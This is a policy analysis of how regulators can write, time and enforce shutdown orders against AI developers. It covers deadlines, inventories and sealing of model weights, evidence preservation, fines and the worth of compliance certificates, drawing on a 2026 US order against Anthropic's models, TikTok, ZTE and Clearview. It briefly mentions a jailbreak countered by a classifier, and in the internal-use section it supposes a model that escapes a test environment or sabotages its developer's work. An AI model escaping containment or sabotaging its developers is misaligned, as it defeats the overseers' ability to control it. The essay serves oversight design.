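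#### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards.

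Access then returned in stages. According to Reddie, the letter of 26 June allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos. General access to Fable followed five days later. Perez calls this a "structured reopening" and finds that existing provisions on stopping AI barely cover such reopenings.

Anthropic had to learn the conditions for this reopening through negotiation, because the first letter described only how to apply for a licence. The remedy, a classifier that blocks a jailbreak, also addressed one of the government's reasons much better than the other. It limits what a foreign intelligence service could do with an account, but it does not stop the service from getting one. If an order describes the danger precisely, both sides can judge whether a proposed fix removes it.

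### Short and long deadlines

A short deadline leaves less time for a dangerous model to do harm, and less time for a developer to hide work or tidy its records. But it also disrupts the people and companies using the model. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, and companies that had built the model into their software had no warning of its suspension. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised these companies to find every tool that called the model and disable or reroute it. That work takes days at a large firm even when nothing goes wrong.

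A government can avoid much of this disruption by acting before release. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June, under protest, at the government's request. Few outside customers could have depended on the model, because it was not yet on general sale.

A longer deadline gives customers time to finish their work and test a replacement. It also gives the developer time to move the forbidden activity elsewhere, and the time needed depends on what has to move. Copying one terabyte of weights to another site over a ten-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes, so even a 90-minute deadline is far too long to prevent it. Renting a few hundred chips under another company's name might take days or weeks, and building a hidden data centre would take many months. Cutting a deadline from 30 days to three therefore makes it harder to move the computing but does almost nothing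 to stop someone from copying the model.

| Time allowed | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | The US order of June 2026 | Little time for harm or concealment | The company cut off people the order did not cover |
| Up to 15 working days | Withdrawal of a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act | Organisations can finish tasks and try a replacement | Long enough to rent computers elsewhere |
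| About four months | The EU ban on AI tools for intimate imagery | All providers get the same notice | Providers can keep selling until the last day |
| Six months | The phase-out of Claude at the US Defense Department | Staff can replace a system they rely on | The decision may change before the date arrives |

An EU authority can allow at most fifteen working days, or three weeks, and can demand faster action when people are in danger. Three weeks is probably enough for an ordinary office tool. A hospital that must validate new software before using it on patients may need longer, and the authority would then have to choose between leaving an unsafe system in use and rushing its replacement.

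#### The federal phase-out of Claude

The longest deadline in the table came from an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the US government. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Most had to stop at once, but the Defense Department and some others got six months to phase it out. In March a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, although Axios' *Scoop* of 12 June 2026 still described Anthropic as blacklisted by the Pentagon.

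The six-month deadline gave a court time to intervene while much of the change was still ahead. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to comply first and argue afterwards, and its customers bore the disruption whoever was right. But a long deadline under legal challenge also gives officials a reason to wait. If they expect a judge to block the measure, they have little reason to spend money on replacing Claude, and if it is not blocked, their agency reaches the final month unprepared. Intermediate dates make waiting less tempting, because an agency that has done nothing misses the first one within weeks.

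#### Dates fixed in legislation

China and the EU have set dates that apply to a whole class of products. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba decided beforehand to disable custom humanlike agents (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026). Companies may therefore over-comply even with advance notice, because removing a feature can be cheaper than working out which versions of it remain lawful.

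The EU's ban on AI tools for producing intimate imagery and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026. The amending law that contains the ban entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so providers had 128 days to prepare. Because the date is the same for every provider, nobody had to negotiate it with each one, and no provider can claim that a competitor got more time.

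The drawback of a general date is that no authority asks individual companies for a plan. When the deadline arrives, officials have no list of the affected tools or who runs them, so they have to search for violations. They can test a public website, at least where the law lets them generate the forbidden material for that purpose, but they can do little about a tool that people downloaded before the deadline.

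A fixed date suits a practice that is harmful whoever engages in it. If the danger comes from one model, an individual order is more suitable, because the regulator can ask the developer for information before the deadline and use that information afterwards.

### A checkable order for the running example

A single deadline would cover actions that need different amounts of time. A developer can stop copying weights within an hour, but its customers may need two weeks to change their software. The regulator in the running example can therefore set a separate date for each action within the 30 days.

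| Day | What the developer must do | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop copying the weights and stop deleting records | A written acknowledgement that names the manager in charge |
| 5 | List every copy of the model and every site where it has run | The location of each copy, a digital fingerprint of the file, and the names of those who can load it |
| 14 | End outside access | The time at which each route closed, and a list of customers and cloud partners |
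| 28 | End internal use | The final list of jobs on the chips, and logs from all 20 sites |
| 29 | Seal the weights | A record of the seal on each copy |
| 30 | Sign a compliance certificate | A statement that covers every earlier step |
| From 31 | Admit inspectors | Access to sites, records and staff |

The daily penalty for using the model starts on day 31, so the developer has two days after internal use ends to find and stop any forgotten script that is still calling it. Even an honest company will probably need this margin at least once, since large companies rarely know about every automated job they run.

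#### Inventory

The inventory is due early so that the regulator can check it while the model is still lawfully running. Inspectors could visit two or three of the 20 sites in the second week and compare the list with what is on the machines. If they find an unlisted copy on day 8, the developer can correct the list without much suspicion, but on day 40 the same omission would look like concealment, and the developer would struggle to prove it was a mistake.

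Each entry in the inventory needs a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the whole file. Identical files have the same fingerprint, and changing a single number in the weights changes it. Inspectors can therefore confirm that a sealed file is the one in the inventory, but they cannot use the fingerprint to recognise a slightly altered copy. The inventory should also name every fine-tuned or distilled version of the model.

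#### Outside access

A developer can close its own website in minutes, but customers reach a model by many other routes. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check alternative model names, automatic fallbacks from one model to another, autonomous agents, and suppliers that pass requests on. When Anthropic brought Fable back on its own services, it had to re-enable the model separately on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An order should require the developer to close each route and record when it did so, because a reseller may keep serving the model after the developer's site has shut.

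#### Internal use

Staff get two weeks longer than customers in this order. They need the time to move code and unfinished work to another model, and the regulator gains a record of ordinary internal use to compare with later logs. If 300 engineers use the model every day until day 28, the regulator can ask what those engineers and the chips that served them did on day 29. The comparison will not catch a developer who plans to cheat and is careful enough to disguise the work earlier.

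The sequence suits cases where the danger comes mainly from the public using the model. If the model broke out of a test environment or sabotaged its own developer's work, internal use is the greater risk, and the regulator should end it on day 0 and customer access later. A regulator that copies an order from an earlier case could easily put these steps in the wrong sequence.

#### Sealing

In the running example, the developer may keep the weights. To seal a copy, the developer encrypts it and gives the regulator part of the key, so that neither can load the copy alone. Sealing does not address copies that the developer left off the inventory, so the inspectors' early visits matter more than the sealing.

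### Why "cease use" is not enough

Suppose the order told the developer only to "cease use" of the model by day 30. On day 31, inspectors find one team running the model on old test questions to compare it with its successor. Another team is training the successor on answers the banned model wrote in the second week. A third is using a version that engineers adjusted slightly and renamed in the spring. The developer could argue that none of this is "use" of "the model", and a court might agree about at least one of the three. The regulator would then have clear evidence of what the teams did, but it would not be clear that they had broken the order.

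The June order had a similar weakness in its central term, "export". Hoefer asks whether that means the weights, running the model, or the capability itself. Export-control rules were designed for handing over an identifiable item, but Anthropic's customers send questions to a model that stays on American servers.

A better order forbids an act that leaves traces on a machine. Nobody can run a model without loading its weights into a computer's memory, so a ban on loading covers every way of running it. The regulator could write: "From the end of day 28, Coordinated Universal Time, the developer must not load the listed weights, or any weights produced by training them further, onto a computer that it owns, rents or controls, or allow anyone else to do so." The regulator could approve exceptions in writing, such as a safety test that inspectors attend.

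This wording settles two of the three disputes. The comparison test and the renamed version both involve loading the weights, so both are breaches. Training a successor on saved answers does not involve loading them, so a regulator that wants to forbid it has to add a separate clause. The regulator may decide not to, because the company's ordinary documents and software will contain text that the model wrote, and nobody could remove all of it. Every large developer would break such a ban by accident, so a narrower ban that inspectors can check is more useful.

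The definition of "the developer" should include subsidiaries, contractors and cloud companies that run the model on its behalf. The deadline also needs a time zone, since a company with offices in California and Singapore could otherwise claim most of an extra day.

### Keeping evidence before deleting anything

Many companies delete records automatically to save space and protect privacy. When Anthropic launched Fable, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Suppose the developer in the running example deletes its logs after 30 days, and the order does not stop the deletion. An inspector who arrives on day 45 can then see logs only from day 15 onward. The logs from the first two weeks, when someone would most likely have copied the weights to an unlisted site, no longer exist, and the developer has broken no rule. The duty to preserve records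 therefore has to start on day 0.

The weights need the same protection. A developer might offer to erase them on the first day as a sign of good faith. This would stop anyone from running the erased file, but inspectors could no longer test whether a suspicious model elsewhere descends from the banned one, or study the behaviour that led to the order.

Deletion would be costly if the order proved wrong or the danger turned out to be fixable. The US government lifted its June controls after 18 days. If Anthropic had erased every copy on 12 June, it would have had to pay to train the model again. Deletion should come only after inspectors have checked the inventory and any appeal has ended, and only with the regulator's written permission.

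Keeping everything also creates risks, because logs can contain private conversations and trade secrets. The regulator needs to know which account called which model, when, from where, and how much computing the request took. It can usually do without the text of the conversations, which the developer can keep under seal in case a specific dispute requires it.

Customers also hold useful evidence. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to keep records of when their access ended and which model replaced Fable. The developer does not control those records, so they can reveal a false closing time in the developer's logs.

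### When to extend the date

An extension is justified when a specific obstacle outside the developer's control makes a step unsafe or impossible by its date. For example, if a hospital is still testing a replacement on day 14, the regulator can let it keep its access for ten more days while all other outside access ends as planned. If the regulator takes a week to approve the sealing method, the developer should get an extra week.

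The developer should ask for an extension before the date passes, show that it has completed the earlier steps, and propose a new date for only the delayed part. Without a finished inventory, the regulator cannot tell whether the request covers one customer or half of the developer's business. A general need for more time to negotiate is a poor reason for an extension. When a government repeatedly postpones a deadline for that reason, as the US did with the sale of TikTok, companies learn to expect further postponements.

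A developer can also profit from extra time it does not need. In the running example, continuing to operate at two sites is worth $10 million a day, so a ten-day extension covering all use would be worth at least $100 million. The developer would earn that money lawfully, with no risk of a fine. Limiting the extension to the hospital's account removes almost all of this gain and still protects the patients.

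## Sanctions a developer will believe

If the regulator refuses an extension, the developer can still earn the same money by secretly running the system past the deadline. Many companies would stop anyway, out of respect for the law or concern for their reputation. For the others, the decision depends on how large the penalty is, how likely inspectors are to discover the violation, and how likely the regulator is to then collect the penalty.

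### The basic condition

Economists usually begin with Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money in other ways. The same reasoning applies to a company. In the simplest case, the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average result, regardless of how much the result might vary.

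Let *g* be the developer's gain from each day of violation, *f* the penalty for each day, and *p* the detection probability. A developer that cheats for *T* days gains *gT* and has a chance *p* of paying *fT*. Its average result is *gT − pfT*. A developer that complies gains nothing and pays nothing, so cheating is worthwhile only if that result is above zero. The developer therefore complies when

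*p × f ≥ g*, or equivalently *p ≥ g/f*.

The number of days cancels out because the gain and the penalty both grow daily. In the running example, the gain is $10 million a day and the penalty is $20 million, so the detection probability must reach 10/20, or 50%. If secret use were worth $15 million a day, the probability would have to reach 75%. If it were worth more than $20 million a day, the penalty would be too small even if inspectors caught every violation.

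For a risk-neutral company, only the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty matters. Doubling the penalty to $40 million would deter the developer as much as doubling the probability of detection, and would cost the public much less, because inspections use staff and equipment while a fine only transfers money. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, explains that in the simplest model the best policy is therefore the highest possible fine with a fairly low chance of detection.

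That advice depends on how the company views risk. Becker reports a common belief among judges that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and he shows that this would be true of offenders who like taking risks. A developer that expects the first company with a much better model to win the whole market may like taking risks too. If so, a small chance of an enormous fine would deter it less than the formula predicts, while a cautious developer would be easier to deter than predicted.

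#### Changing the assumptions

The 50% figure assumes that the developer keeps its gain even when caught, and that the regulator charges for every day of a violation it finds, always reaches the right verdict and always collects the full amount. The table shows how the required detection probability changes when only one of these assumptions changes.

| Situation | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
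| The running example | 50% |
| The regulator also takes away the gain | 33% |
| The regulator wrongly clears 10% of violators and wrongly punishes 10% of compliant developers whose cases it decides | 62.5% |
| The regulator collects the penalty in only 60% of the cases it proves | 83% |
| The regulator can prove only half the days | 100% |

Taking away the developer's gain raises the cost of getting caught from $20 million to $30 million a day, so a one-in-three chance of getting caught is enough to deter the developer. This works well for money from sales, but secret internal use may instead help the developer build a better successor model. The regulator would then also have to stop the developer from using the successor, or estimate how much the head start was worth.

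If the logs prove only half the days of violation, the penalty falls to an average of $10 million per actual day. That is no more than the gain, so the penalty would deter the developer only if detection were certain. Settling for half the penalty has the same effect. The duty to preserve records from day 0 therefore helps deter violations as well as investigate them.

Clearing a violator and punishing a compliant developer are both errors that weaken deterrence. If *a* and *c* are their respective chances, Polinsky and Shavell's condition becomes *p(1 − a − c)f ≥ g*, where *p* is the chance that the regulator takes up the case, whether or not the developer has cheated. Raising *c* weakens deterrence as much as raising *a* by the same amount, because wrongful punishment makes compliance less rewarding.

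### Legal ceilings and a developer's income

One can judge the size of the $20 million daily maximum in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives by comparing it with a leading developer's daily revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian technology site's report on both companies' results. OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The table gives these and other figures as daily averages.

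| Measure | Amount per day | $20 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $184 million | 11% |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $109 million | 18% |
| OpenAI's revenue at an annual pace of $50 billion | $137 million | 15% |
| OpenAI's revenue at an annual pace of $70 billion | $192 million | 10% |
| Anthropic's operating income, second quarter of 2026 | $11 million | 182% |

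The two figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue show how uncertain such numbers can be. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The reports may count different things, but a regulator that based a penalty on press coverage could be wrong by 40%. The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

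#### Why revenue is a poor measure of the gain

Revenue overstates the gain because a company has to spend money to earn it. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, but its operating income was only about $1 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Against that income, $20 million a day looks severe. But operating income is also a poor measure, since it subtracts spending on future models that would continue whether or not the company obeyed an order. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), but that doesn't mean its models had become worthless.

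A company's total revenue also includes products the order doesn't affect. When Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in June, its other models stayed available, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI models suddenly go offline*. Many customers can switch to another of the company's models, and the company then loses much less revenue than the withdrawn model earned.

Revenue matters most when a developer openly defies an order and keeps selling the model. Detection is then practically certain, so the developer only has to compare its earnings with the penalty. Suppose the banned model brought in about $61 million a day, a third of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Computing and infrastructure cost about 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). At that rate,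 the model would still earn about $28 million a day after those costs, more than the maximum fine. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that the fine alone might not stop a leading developer from openly defying an order. The Attorney General would probably need a court order as well.

Secret internal use, by contrast, brings in no money from customers. Its value lies in faster research and a stronger position against rivals, which do not appear in the accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. If managers believe that, they may value a few months of forbidden use at far more than $10 million a day. But companies have a reason to make their plans sound decisive in a prospectus, so a regulator should not treat the claim as a measurement of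 what forbidden use is worth.

The accounts are more useful for showing whether a company can pay. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay the maximum fine of $20 million a day for 18 years. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, or about $118 million a day, and the maximum fine would have increased that loss by about a sixth. Neither company would run out of money quickly, so the legal maximum, not the company's wealth, limits the penalty.

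A company about to sell shares could also fear a public finding that it had secretly broken a shutdown order more than it fears the fine. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, estimated that the June order reduced the chance of Anthropic selling shares to the public before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product. The government soon lifted the order, and Anthropic filed its prospectus in October.

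#### Three percent of turnover

The EU caps the fine at 3% of annual turnover, or about eleven days' worth, however long the violation lasts, so a long violation can become profitable. If a company with a turnover of €20 billion gains €10 million a day from secret use, the maximum fine of €600 million exceeds the gain for the first 60 days when detection is certain. When the probability of detection is 50%, the expected fine is at most €300 million, which exceeds the gain for only the first 30 days. After that, the developer would expect to profit from cheating even if being caught always brought the maximum fine.

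A fast-growing company may take in the amount of the maximum fine in far less than eleven days, because the AI Act bases the fine on turnover from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to Financial Express, and 3% of that is about $138 million. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, the company took in that much in about 18 hours. The maximum would rise sharply in 2027, because Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was already about $33 billion, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. A regulator choosing between a fine in December 2026 and one in January 2027 would have a good reason to wait.

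### Whether the regulator will act

A developer also has to believe that the regulator will use its powers. If *q* is the chance that the regulator collects the penalty after proving a violation, the condition becomes *p × q × f ≥ g*. In the running example, *q* must be at least 50%, even with perfect detection. *q* can fall if a president declines to enforce a law, a government reverses a ban it has just activated, or a company has nothing in the country to seize, as happened in three earlier cases.

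#### The TikTok law

In April 2024 the United States passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business by 19 January 2025 or see the app banned. The penalties applied to the companies that ByteDance depended on. An app store or hosting company that kept serving TikTok after the deadline risked a penalty of up to $5,000 for each US user. TikTok had about 170 million US users, so the theoretical maximum was around $850 billion.

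TikTok had offered to accept close monitoring if it could stay under ByteDance's ownership. Under its proposed security agreement, the US software company Oracle would have stored American users' data and inspected TikTok's source code, and the government could have suspended the app for certain breaches. The government rejected the offer. A Justice Department official told the court that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. TikTok's engineers would have kept changing the code in the meantime.

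In December 2024, in *TikTok v. Garland*, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law. The judges deferred to the government's view that it lacked the visibility and resources to monitor the agreement and could not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. Their reasoning applies to any agreement that lets a regulator shut something down after a breach, because the regulator can use that power only if it detects the breach. A sale, by contrast, would remove the owner whose motives worried the government, leaving officials much less to monitor.

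For an AI developer, a comparable step would be to give someone else control of the weights or the chips. But the court was reviewing an act of Congress about a foreign adversary, after years of failed negotiations. A domestic developer could reasonably expect judges to ask harder questions before accepting that monitoring would fail.

The Supreme Court also upheld the law, on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline in the United States late the next day and returned about half a day later, after the incoming president promised to delay enforcement. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, provided that the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced. President Trump gave no such certification. He ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law, and kept renewing the order:

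| Date of order | Enforcement suspended until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The parties completed a deal on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%. The law did lead to a change of ownership, but through a negotiation with the president, and the penalty played little visible part after the first day. Any company facing a US deadline can now point to a case in which Congress, an appeals court and the Supreme Court all supported the deadline and the government still did not enforce it.

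#### ZTE

A regulator can prepare a sanction in advance, as the US Commerce Department did with ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In March 2017 ZTE admitted illegally sending American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. The department suspended $300 million of this. It also suspended a seven-year ban on American companies supplying ZTE, on the condition that ZTE kept to the agreement and told the truth.

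ZTE had told officials that it would discipline the employees responsible. When the department asked for proof in early 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent most of them letters of reprimand and had paid their bonuses in full. The department activated the ban in April. It had to prove only that ZTE had made false statements about its own compliance, not that it had made another illegal shipment. ZTE relied on American chips and software, and within a month it had stopped its main operations.

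President Trump then intervened, citing lost jobs in China. Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion, replaced its board and senior managers, and placed $400 million in escrow, which the department could seize if ZTE broke the agreement again. For ten years, ZTE also had to pay for outside compliance coordinators whom the department chose. The department lifted the ban in July and replaced it with another suspended ban, this time for ten years.

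The ban had been in force for 89 days. It was painful enough to make ZTE accept terms that few companies would otherwise accept, but so destructive that the president did not let it last. The escrow account was a more proportionate threat for the next violation, because the department could take $400 million without closing a company that employed tens of thousands of people.

#### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial-recognition service. In October 2022 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the company €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting photographs of people in France without a legal basis and to delete those it held. Clearview had two months to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 for each day of delay.

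Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and in 2023 the CNIL demanded a further €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at the daily rate. The CNIL did not have to find the photographs on a server in the United States, because the missing proof was enough to trigger the penalty. This approach solves much of the problem of checking compliance, but the regulator still has to collect the money. Clearview had no office in France and argued that European law did not apply to it. No payment of either sum has become public, and in October 2025 the privacy group noyb complained that the company was ignoring its European fines.

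European authorities have therefore looked for people and organizations they can reach. In 2021 the Swedish authority fined the country's police force 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview. When the Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, it said it would examine whether the company's directors were personally liable. A leading AI developer is usually easier to reach than Clearview because it has customers, offices and cloud contracts in many countries. But a regulator in a small market could face the same difficulty if the developer left that market.

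### Choosing a remedy

The regulator can use several sanctions together, since each fails in different circumstances.

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rising daily fines | They make long violations increasingly expensive | They discourage a developer from confessing late |
| A bond posted in advance | The regulator already holds the money | It ties up an honest developer's funds |
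| A suspended ban | The regulator can activate it quickly | It may be too destructive to keep in force |
| Personal liability | Managers cannot pass a prison sentence to the company | Junior staff may take the blame |
| Orders to cloud providers and app stores | These firms gain little from the violation | They cannot stop use on the developer's own computers |

#### Rising fines

Suppose the daily fine in the running example doubled to $40 million after 30 days. A developer that cheated for 60 days would risk $1.8 billion in fines to gain $600 million, so the detection probability needed to deter it would fall to 33%. For a violation of 30 days or less, the probability needed would still be 50%.

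A fine that rises over time can also discourage a developer from reporting its own violation. An executive who discovers secret use on day 50 may decide that the fine is already too large to risk confessing. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider whether a company had disclosed its violation voluntarily, but it does not specify how much that would reduce the penalty. A fixed discount would be more useful because the executive could calculate it before calling the regulator.

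Fines should also rise with the scale of the violation. Polinsky and Shavell use the term "marginal deterrence" for penalties that discourage someone who breaks the law from doing something worse. The running example lacks this, because the fine is $20 million a day whether a developer secretly uses the system at two sites or all 20. Only the higher risk of detection would then discourage a developer that has already decided to cheat from using more sites.

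#### Bonds

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares enforcing limits on AI computing with collecting taxes. An employer can withhold tax before paying wages, or the tax authority can pursue the unpaid tax later. A bond resembles withholding. The developer deposits money when the order takes effect and gets it back once inspectors are satisfied.

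If the inspectors need 90 days after the deadline, the developer could make $900 million from secret use before they finish. With a 50% detection probability, the bond must be at least $1.8 billion. This equals 90 days of fines at $20 million a day, so the bond is no larger a threat than the fine. Its advantage is that the regulator does not have to collect the money, which raises *q*. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up $1.8 billion for 90 days would cost an honest developer about $22 million, or less if the account paid interest. A leading developer could afford this, but a small one might need a bank to guarantee the bond.

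The regulator needs clear rules for returning the bond. If officials can keep extending the inspection, holding the bond amounts to a fine without a hearing, and a compliant developer has as much to fear as one that cheats.

#### Suspended bans and personal liability

A suspended ban suits a developer that has already broken one agreement. The company accepts the ban as part of a settlement, as ZTE did, and the regulator can later activate it without starting a new case. The ban could cover releasing new models or buying chips. Either ban would hurt the company's future business more than its current customers, so the regulator could keep it in force more easily than a ban on everything the company sells.

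Personal liability helps when managers' interests differ from their company's. A manager whose shares rise with every new model may accept a risk that the company should refuse. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state should use fines to the limit of an offender's wealth before using prison, because prison is a burden on everyone. Since a leading developer's wealth far exceeds the legal ceilings on fines, their argument favours raising those ceilings first. Prison may still be justified for a manager who knowingly signs a false statement, because the company could reimburse the manager for a fine. The Kill Switch Act's civil penalties would apply only to the company.

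#### Orders to other companies

The TikTok ban shows why enforcement through other companies can be so effective. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores on the night of the deadline and kept it out until 13 February, well after the president had promised not to enforce the law. What they earned from one app (*g* in the basic condition) was tiny compared with the potential fine (*f*), so even a small chance of enforcement was enough to make them comply. They restored TikTok after the Attorney General assured them in writing that they would face no liability.

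Oracle took a different view of the same risk and helped bring TikTok back online within a day. A regulator therefore cannot assume every supplier will be equally cautious, and one willing cloud company may be enough to keep a model running.

In the running example, app stores could do nothing about secret use by the developer's staff. If the developer rented some of its 20 sites from cloud providers, the regulator could order those providers to cut off the accounts that ran the banned model, and they would have little reason to risk a fine to protect a tenant. At sites the developer owns, only suppliers of chips, repairs and electricity would have any influence, and cutting off those supplies would also stop the permitted work.

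### Objections and replies

Heavy penalties can discourage lawful activity as well as violations. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistaken findings have this effect, and that people who fear being wrongly found at fault often take excessive precautions. A developer that feared a fine of $20 million a day over one forgotten script might switch off related models that the order permits, and hospitals or small firms would lose the use of them. The regulator can reduce this problem by reserving the highest fines for deliberate or concealed use and setting low fines for errors that the developer reports and fixes. It can also spend more on accurate investigations, which also improve deterrence.

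A sanction may hurt users who had nothing to do with the violation. This is a strong reason to start with fines, which do not interrupt anyone's service. If the regulator needs to go further, it can restrict the developer's access to new chips or delay its next release before it restricts models that people already rely on. But a developer that knows officials will never disrupt its customers has an incentive to make as many important services as possible depend on it.

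A president or minister can reverse a sanction for reasons unrelated to compliance, as happened with TikTok and ZTE. Lawmakers can make this harder by requiring the regulator to act within a fixed time after a finding, or by having a bond pass to the treasury automatically unless a court intervenes. The TikTok case suggests that such rules have limits, because the TikTok law also set a date and allowed only one extension. Money already in escrow is safer than a future fine, because officials would have to return it publicly rather than simply do nothing. Some flexibility is still desirable, since the June order against Anthropic may have rested on weak evidence and few people would want a law that made it impossible to lift.

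Very large penalties may also deter less than moderate ones because developers don't expect a government to impose them. The $850 billion maximum in the TikTok law exceeded the annual income of most countries. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the regulator would collect $20 million a day after proving a violation, but only a 20% chance that it would collect $60 million. The expected penalty for a proven violation is then $18 million a day under the lower fine and $12 million under the higher one. In the running example, the lower fine would deter the developer if the chance of detection were at least 56%, while the higher fine would require at least 83%. Before tripling a penalty, lawmakers should therefore ask whether a regulator would still impose it on a company that millions of people use.

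## What a developer's claim of compliance is worth

On day 30 of the running example, the regulator receives a letter saying the developer has carried out the order. A developer that complied would send this letter, but so would almost any developer still using the model at two of its sites, because failing to send it would prompt an inspection. The letter helps the regulator only if it is harder for violators to write than for honest developers.

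### How a statement changes the regulator's belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this precise. Let *h* be the chance that a compliant developer makes a given statement and *v* the chance that a violator makes it. The regulator began with an 80% belief that the developer would comply, so after receiving the statement its belief should be

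*0.80h / (0.80h + 0.20v)*.

If compliant developers and violators are equally likely to make the statement, *h* and *v* cancel out and the belief stays at 80%. A longer or more emphatic letter doesn't change the belief either if a violator would be just as likely to write it.

Suppose the regulator asks for a compliance certificate, and the manager who signs it is personally liable if it is false. Of 100 developers, 80 have complied, and all of them sign. Of the 20 violators, six (30%) can't find a manager willing to take the risk, and the other 14 sign. Since 80 of its 94 certificates are true, the regulator can be about 85% confident in any one of them.

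| Violators who would refuse to sign | Belief in compliance after a signed certificate |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 80% | 95% |

The 30% is invented, but the table shows that a signed certificate is strong evidence of compliance only if most violators would be too afraid to sign one. About four in five would have to refuse before the regulator could be 95% sure that a developer who signed had complied.

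A regulator learns more from a refusal than from a signature. If all compliant developers signed, anyone who refused would be a violator. In practice, some honest companies will refuse too, perhaps because their lawyers dislike the wording. If 5% of compliant developers refused, they would account for four of the ten refusals. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a party's failure to cooperate as grounds for presuming a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural violation. With that many innocent developers among the refusals, a separate penalty for not filing is much safer than a presumption of guilt.

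Asking the same manager to sign again next month adds almost nothing, because someone who has lied once will probably repeat the lie.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose the developer lists 14 copies of the weights, and inspectors find all 14 at the stated locations with matching fingerprints. The list is correct, but if a fifteenth copy exists, it is incomplete, and the inspectors could not discover this by checking the 14 listed copies.

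The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For about twenty years, it mostly examined declared material at declared facilities, one facility at a time. Then in 1991 it uncovered a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, a country it had been inspecting. The agency's governing board confirmed that inspectors had to assess whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved a model for additional agreements that give inspectors access to more information and more places.

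It has remained hard to establish that a country has declared all its nuclear material. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not deal with this problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the country concerned. In 2024, 137 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional one. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. In another 61, it could say this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. Those countries were not necessarily hiding anything, but even an experienced inspectorate with special legal access could reach the stronger conclusion for little more than half of the 137.

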